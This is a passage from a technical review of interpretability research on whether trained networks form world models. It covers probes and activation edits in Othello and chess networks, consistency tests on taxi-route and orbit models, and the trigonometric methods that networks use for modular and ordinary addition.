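| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The low error rates come from nonlinear probes, the kind that did well even on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe could not have worked out the board from the moves on its own. Training must have made the board much easier to recover.

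Li and colleagues then edited the network's activations to change the board position that the probe decoded. For example, they might change a white disc on E6 to black by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old position from information the edit had not reached. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions.

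In another 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game can reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the paper, because no game in the training data could have led to such a board, so the network must have applied something like the rule for legal moves to the edited position.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board in a simple linear form, though Li and colleagues had concluded from their linear probes that it did not. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with at most 75% with black and white.

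The reason is that colour depends on both whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white otherwise. Write m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = 1 for Black's turn and −1 for White's. The colour is then m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, and no weighted sum of m and t gives the right answer in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded. Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

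*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that when a linear probe fails, the network may still hold the information in another form. Researchers can also miss it by choosing the wrong labels.

The linear form made editing much simpler. A linear probe supplies a direction v for each label, and Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations x with x + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for the discs the latest move flipped, so the network represented changes to the board as well as its current state.

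However, the network's representation of the board did not explain everything it did. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may use both the board and simpler rules.

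### Chess

These edits worked well on the network trained on random games, but Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human games had been too small. Karvonen trained transformers to predict 16 million human chess games, written in ordinary chess notation, one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

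To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

After the edit, the network treated the deleted pawn's square as empty in at least some cases. The share of moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only on the edited board. For example, the network might move a queen onto the square that the pawn had occupied. Much of the improvement, however, could have come from the edit stopping the network from moving the pawn. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

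The chess network also represented the players' skill, which is not part of the board position. A linear probe distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then had the network play against a standard chess program from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to the network's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. This may be because positions full of random moves resemble those from weak players' games, so the network had been predicting weak moves.

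### Places and dates in large models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied the method to Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict dates, such as the year a historical figure died. For the largest model, the location probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. The date probes reached 0.84 for deaths, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for news headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

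A probe could score this well without the model having a map. If the activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole country left out each time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. This is evidence that the model represents some real geography, but Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the result could be similar if the activations recorded only which larger or smaller region each place is in.

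The evidence that the model uses these coordinates is weaker than it is for the board games. In one experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark gave a smaller Llama-2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". When they set the activity of one neuron that tracks dates to different values, the predicted decade changed in all three cases.

More recent work has repeated the basic finding. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that a model represents longitude as a circle, which correctly places 179° east near 179° west. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan with an R² of 0.988. A probe on an untrained network still reached about 0.5, so this control is needed to judge how much of the score comes from training.

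Such a map is also only part of a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a ranking by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that runs from a look-up table, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets), to a simulator that can predict, for example, what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell places the findings about place names at the level of a map. A language model that tracks who is doing what in a story is more like an orrery. In early 2025, Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a detailed simulator.

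### Replications and disputes since 2025

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 3% and 6%. Previous training on ordinary text often made the results worse.

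Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations. After finding the best way to map one model's activations onto another's, they reported similarity scores from 69% to 97%. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies, but their claim seems too strong. Two networks that process the same moves might have similar activations because both encode the moves, so similarity alone does not show that either uses a representation of the board. The study is better evidence that the ability to learn the game does not depend on one architecture.

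In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They could use a probe trained on one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as well as with that game's own probe. When a list of moves was legal in both games, they could control which rules the network applied by changing a pattern in its middle layers.

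In another pair of games, the rules were identical but the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two games seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After rotating one set to best match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. The network had therefore arranged its two boards in the same way despite the different tokens.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about chess. They trained 24 networks and had a program play against each one, choosing the legal moves that made a linear probe most wrong about the board. If the networks relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have been a good way to make them play illegal moves. It often worked poorly, and sometimes less well than letting the network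 choose the moves for both sides. In the networks trained by next-token prediction on the largest datasets, more than four-fifths of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so the probe had enough of the position right to rule them out.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted play no causal role in most of their networks. This does not directly contradict Karvonen, because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer and labeled pieces as black and white. Karvonen labeled them "mine" and "yours", and found the most accurate boards at the sixth layer of an eight-layer network and the twelfth layer of a sixteen-layer one. A network may use the board in its middle layers and have little use for it by the last layer, when it has already chosen a move. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would help to settle the disagreement.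 For now, their results show that a probe can be accurate without explaining much about why a network makes mistakes.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

Under the definition used so far, a representation carries information about its subject, and the system uses it as information about that subject. Philosophers commonly add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A fuel gauge meets all three conditions. Its needle varies with the level in the tank, the driver relies on it, and it can stick at "full" when the tank is empty. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because smoke without a fire is not a mistake.

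An error requires a standard of correctness, which training can supply for a network. If a network has patterns for the disc on square E6 because keeping track of that square lowered the loss, then the pattern for a black disc is wrong when the disc is white. Likewise, a toad makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet if its perceptual states evolved to catch flies.

A probe with good controls tests whether a network's activations contain certain information, and an intervention tests whether the network uses it. Interventions can also cause errors. In Othello-GPT, for example, if the moves played put a white disc on E6 but researchers edit the activations to encode a black one, the network predicts moves that are legal only if the disc is black.

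| What the network may represent | Information | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes, after edits |
| The board in Karvonen's chess networks | Yes | Yes, with side effects | Yes, after edits |
| Dates in Llama-2 | Yes | In a few examples | In a few examples |
| Coordinates in the Manhattan network | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

Errors that occur without any editing would be more convincing, because the researchers did not create them. If a network misrepresents the board, its illegal moves should be legal on the board it represents. Balogh and Jelasity found that this was true of between 30% and 39% of the illegal moves made by next-token networks trained on only 500,000 games. The figure is lower for networks trained on larger datasets, which suggests that most of their mistakes have another cause, although the doubts about the last layer apply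 here too.

### Is a board game too simple?

One objection is that Othello is a closed world, with 64 squares and a few exact rules, in which a list of moves determines the position. Texts leave things out, contradict each other and contain lies, and no list of squares could describe everything they are about. Othello-GPT also had nothing else to learn, and almost every prediction depended on the board, whereas many words in ordinary prose are easy to predict without knowing anything about the situation being described.

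It is true, as the objection says, that success at Othello does not show that a chatbot has a model of the world. The experiments were not meant to represent ordinary language. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), which preceded Othello-GPT, recommends chess because researchers know the exact state of the board and can check a network against it. But Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a network trained only to predict tokens can learn only which tokens tend to follow which.

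There is less evidence that the same thing happens with ordinary language. Karvonen's network inferred the players' skill from human games, which is closer to inferring something about the author of a text. Llama-2 learned its maps and dates from ordinary text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used artificial descriptions of where objects are, and reports that probes could recover the positions and that interventions indicated that the models used them. These studies cover small parts of what people write about, and none of them tests a representation as thoroughly as the Othello experiments did.

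The objection is weaker for multiplication because arithmetic, like Othello, is a closed world with exact rules. But multiplication is rare in ordinary text, so learning the general procedure would improve a language model's predictions much less than tracking the board improved Othello-GPT's.

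## Tests of whether a world model is consistent

Probes and interventions can show that a network represents particular facts, such as who holds square E6 in a game of Othello, but they are less informative about whether those facts are consistent with each other. A network might track most squares in most games and still treat the same position differently depending on which moves led to it. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network, by comparing its predictions after different sequences of moves that reach the same position.

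### Same state, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show how a program can predict well without any model of the situation. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven will predict only legal moves until a column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

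The state of this game is the number of discs in each column. Two states can allow the same next move, and even the same next hundred moves, and differ only in which longer sequences they allow, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, as long as the world has finitely many states and fixed rules and its description contains no duplicate states.

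Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test with two parts, compression and distinction. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The compression part checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction part takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network gets right. A perfect model scores 1 on both parts, and the program that ignores the board has a recall of 0.

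For example, "6 × 7" and "50 − 8" have the same value, so a consistent model of arithmetic should give the same answer to "6 × 7 + 5" and "50 − 8 + 5". It should also give different answers to "6 × 7" and "6 × 8". A model could fail this test even if it answered most single questions correctly.

### The taxi network

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers that they trained on routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of each move. One dataset contained the shortest routes, another contained routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and a third contained random walks.

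All three networks predicted a legal next move almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. The networks did worse on the consistency test and in an experiment with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
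|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The two networks trained on short routes mostly failed to plan a new route after a detour, which a driver with a map can do. They probably failed because their training data contained no routes with a wrong turn.

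The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the impossible streets.

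The training data mattered in Othello too. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both parts of the test, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is better evidence that a model can be accurate without being consistent than evidence about current systems.

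### A good map that the network loses its place on

A network could produce an inconsistent set of routes because it has a bad map, or because it has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its current location. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found evidence that the random-walk network has a good map. They could identify the current intersection from its activations, and probes recovered the next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

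They also showed that the network uses this information. In 200 test cases, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network chose the correct move from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections. A separate pattern encoded the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

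The network predicted illegal moves mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores the patterns for thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network then predicts a move that is legal there. The signal was weakest when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination, which happens in only 0.1% of the training data.

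This changes how to interpret a low compression score. The researchers examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection. The activations encoded that intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of successful rides with forced detours from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so the reply explains only part of the result. It also does not explain the results of the other two networks, whose activations identified only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk network.

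Changes to the network and its training can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on this task from using 48 layers instead of 12. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several tokens at once improved compression.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found that the steps a training sequence leaves out also affect what a network learns. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states, in which actions obeyed a rule, such as "right" always undoing "left". If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2. Networks that received every intermediate state learned the moves in their data but did no better than chance on other moves that followed from the rule. When the researchers hid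 the intermediate states from the input, transformers predicted at least 93% of these moves correctly.

Small language models fine-tuned on family relationships showed a similar effect. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never inferred the missing facts, while models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" identified 73% of the missing grandparents. But neither kind of training taught networks that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the starting state. Training on individual steps can therefore fail to teach a network the rule that connects them, even when the steps determine that rule.

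### The orbit network

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict the planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits goes on to learn something like Newton's law.

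They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals so that positions could serve as tokens. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

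The researchers repeated this with thousands of simulated systems. They summarised the network's predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and got a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they applied the same search to predictions based on the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

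There is little reason to think the network was computing these formulas. The search could use sines and cosines, and it will return something strange if no simple law fits the predictions. The predictions followed no single law, and that is the important result. Another concern is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so a network cannot work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two force values for every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

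### What a network generalises from

The force experiment is one case of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. The test examines how a network extends a few examples and, despite its name, does not read the network's activations. A few examples always fit many rules, so how the network extends them shows which similarities it relies on.

Suppose researchers label arithmetic expressions 0 or 1 at random, but give expressions of equal value the same label. They train a network to label "6 × 7" as 1 and "6 × 8" as 0, then test it on "2 × 21". The network will answer 1 if it generalises from the expressions' values, since 6 × 7 and 2 × 21 both equal 42, but generalising from their digits would not reliably give that answer. Repeating the test with many random labellings makes it unlikely that the result depends on one lucky labelling.

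For orbits, the researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the answer depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. In Othello, networks tended to group different boards together if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. This fits next-token prediction, which directly rewards getting the legal moves right.

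These results are compatible with the earlier evidence that a network trained on Othello represents the board, because a network may represent a distinction without relying on it when it learns a new task. The Othello results are also less negative than the main scores suggest. When the transformer learned to judge which colour had more discs, having first trained on games raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%, so some of what it had learned about the board carried over. Grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map either, since the random-walk taxi network also produces similar patterns for intersections with the same legal moves.

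### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Dividing coordinates into tokens hides which positions are close together, because each of the 7,000 tokens starts with an unrelated random vector. Even after training, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a distorted representation of position cannot accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate gravity.

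Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up as it predicted further ahead, until the predicted planets flew off to infinity or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the transformer to correct these errors. With both changes, it predicted better than the best networks that used tokens.

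What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the dimensions with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first solution Keplerian, because it fits a curve to the whole orbit, and the second Newtonian.

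The reason two positions favour a Newtonian solution is that they are enough to calculate the next one if the force is known. For a short time step Δt,

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**ₜ(Δt)².

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, and **a**ₜ is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse in the usual way, but it can calculate the acceleration from the planet's current position.

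This is good evidence that transformers can learn a force, but it does not show that they discover Newton's law by themselves. Every orbit had a sun of the same mass, so the network did not need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the test with a few force labels. They also limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Without that limit, the network learned the Keplerian solution, which made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone therefore did not favor the deeper law.

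Other work also suggests that the original result depends on the set-up. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept next-token prediction but also trained a network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts of positions, even though the forecasts didn't use those outputs. In a study described by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a transformer trained on oscillating systems represented the matrix exponential, which physicists use to solve the equations for such systems. Editing that representation changed the predictions as the formula requires.

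In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the orbit study tests whether models have so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether they can. The replies show that some networks do learn the relevant physics. In the two orbit studies, however, the researchers designed the training using physics they already knew, which nobody could do for a network looking for an unknown law.

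### Pulleys and explanations

A language model can also explain its answers, which makes another kind of inconsistency possible. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted methods from research on human reasoning to test language models on pulley systems. The models had to estimate mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system multiplies the force applied to it. With a mechanical advantage of 4, a pull of 100 newtons can lift a load of 400 newtons. The models gave the exact answer only slightly more often than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the correct values. The estimates depended on relevant features, such as the number of ropes and pulleys, and not on irrelevant ones, such as the thickness of the rope.

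In another experiment, the models compared a working system with a fake one whose parts were not connected. They correctly chose the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time, but their explanations did not mention that the other system was unconnected. The explanations often treated both systems as working and justified the choice by counting the ropes supporting the load.

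Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may have an internal model of the pulleys that is separate from the reasoning they write out. A shortcut could also produce this pattern. If working systems tend to share features that unconnected ones lack, a model could pick the working one without representing how force passes through the ropes. Intervening on the activations could help decide between these explanations.

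### Collections of heuristics

A network may get most answers right by combining many heuristics, each of which works in part of the domain. This would be intermediate between having a consistent world model and memorising answers. Karvonen, Rager and two co-authors proposed this for the Othello network in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024).

They found that the network seems to work out who holds each disc from many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule's answer is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Other parts of the network recognise arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Individual neurons in three layers detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh,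 Wen and colleagues, 2025) has since automated the search for such neurons.

The 2024 report's best guess is that the network uses a collection of heuristics, but it does not rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure. Commenters on the report pointed out that the network has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves, so the network cannot update the board one move at a time. It has to do many checks in parallel, and even a compact procedure carried out this way would look like a mass of local rules. Whether the rules amount to one procedure may depend on whether a short description could generate all of them.

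The heuristics reading is also compatible with the intervention experiments. It concerns how the network works out the board, while the experiments show that the network uses the result. The Othello network trained on random games does well on the consistency test, so a large enough collection of rules may behave like a consistent model within its domain. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, expects the difference between such a collection and a real model to appear outside that domain. A person who understands Othello could play on a board with ten rows and columns, but rules about particular squares would not transfer. Mitchell compares such a network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles.

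The taxi networks trained on short routes fit this description better than the others, because they did well on efficient routes but failed after a few wrong turns. Researchers have found that language models use similar collections of rules to do arithmetic.

### Would people pass?

People's models of the world are not fully consistent either. Someone who knows that Nevada is east of California may assume that Reno is east of Los Angeles, although it is further west. A child may answer "7 × 8" immediately but hesitate over "8 × 7", which is a small failure to treat equal expressions alike. Kepler could predict orbits but did not have Newton's law, so he would probably have failed the force test too. If people have world models despite such failures, then failing one of these tests doesn't show that a system lacks one.

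Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. She guesses that limits on memory, speed and energy force people to form more abstract models, because they cannot learn as many specific rules as a large network can. Neither of the studies by Vafa and colleagues tested people.

People can repair their models. A driver who ends up on an unexpected street can look at a map, and a child who learns that the order of factors doesn't matter can stop treating "7 × 8" and "8 × 7" as separate facts. The taxi and orbit networks had no such opportunity during the tests. A fairer comparison would teach people the routes through an unfamiliar town using only lists of directions, and then force them to take detours.

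## How trained networks represent numbers and add them

The taxi and orbit experiments compared a network's answers with those of a consistent model. For addition, researchers have gone further and worked out much of how a network computes the answer. The most complete result comes from a tiny network that learned a single kind of sum. Ordinary language models use some of the same methods in a messier way.

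### Adding on a circle

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count starts again from 0 whenever it reaches 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each problem consisted of two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the network had to predict the answer. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

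Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5 or is larger than 4. The network had to learn how the numbers are related from the answers alone.

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The method needs no separate step for subtracting 12, because a full turn leads back to the start.

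The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add angles A and B, it uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to an angle of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

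With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses five circles. Each circle places the number a at the angle 360° × ka/113, with its own value of k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52). An answer that is off by one is about 45° from the correct one on the first circle and more than 110° away on the others. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

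Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the predictions worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

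### Grokking

The network soon answered all of its training problems correctly but still did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network had been building the method long before its accuracy on new problems jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked its progress by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually formed, although accuracy on new problems hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers. The network shed these answers between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and its accuracy on new problems jumped only then.

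The researchers trained the network with weight decay, which shrinks the weights unless they are helping to reduce the loss. Memorising the answers and using trigonometry both solve the training problems, but trigonometry does so with smaller weights. Networks without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a theory of grokking in which a part of the network that memorises competes with a part that generalises.

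Grokking is therefore a real case of the problem the two coin networks illustrated, in which a table and a compact procedure have the same loss. Here the pressure towards small weights favoured the procedure. The amount of data mattered too. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough examples, the network improved on the training problems and new ones at the same time.

### What was new about the method

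The training data contained no angles, sines or circles, and nobody programmed the network to use them. The network learned a procedure that was absent from its data, which is a counterexample to the claim that a network can only repeat what its data contain. Mathematicians have known the trigonometric identities it uses for centuries, so the procedure was new only to the network.

However, the researchers supplied the operation by including the correct answer in every training example. The network only found a way to calculate modular addition. To invent multiplication, a system would have to come up with the operation itself.

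The network also cannot add modulo 114 or use its sums for anything else, so it has hardly learned a concept in the sense of a reusable unit that combines with others. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a transformer trained on modular multiplication learned to turn it into addition by using discrete logarithms, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths.

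### Numbers on a helix

Most of a language model's training text has nothing to do with arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three such models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the activations for a number a are approximately

h(a) = C · B(a),

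where C is a matrix of weights that they fitted to the activations, and B(a) is a list of nine quantities. The first is a itself. The other eight are cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that moves forward while going round in a circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix.

The circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position on it. Each increase of 1 is a 36° turn on this circle, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95.

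To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for one number with the fitted helix for another. For example, they might give a model "20 + 59", insert the helix for 36 in place of 20, and measure how much this raised the score of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. For comparison, they repeated the test with the real activations for the inserted number, and with a summary that kept only the nine directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the increase in the score for GPT-J.

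| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine-direction summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The helix preserves most of what GPT-J needs for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the summary on the other two tasks, so the model must also use information about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the real helix hurt addition about as much as deleting all the activations for the number.

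In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices of both numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the remaining layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices using the same identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this step. The evidence for how GPT-J combines the helices is therefore weaker than the evidence for how it represents the numbers and their sum.

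### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of it from about 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how these features influence each other, then tested their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

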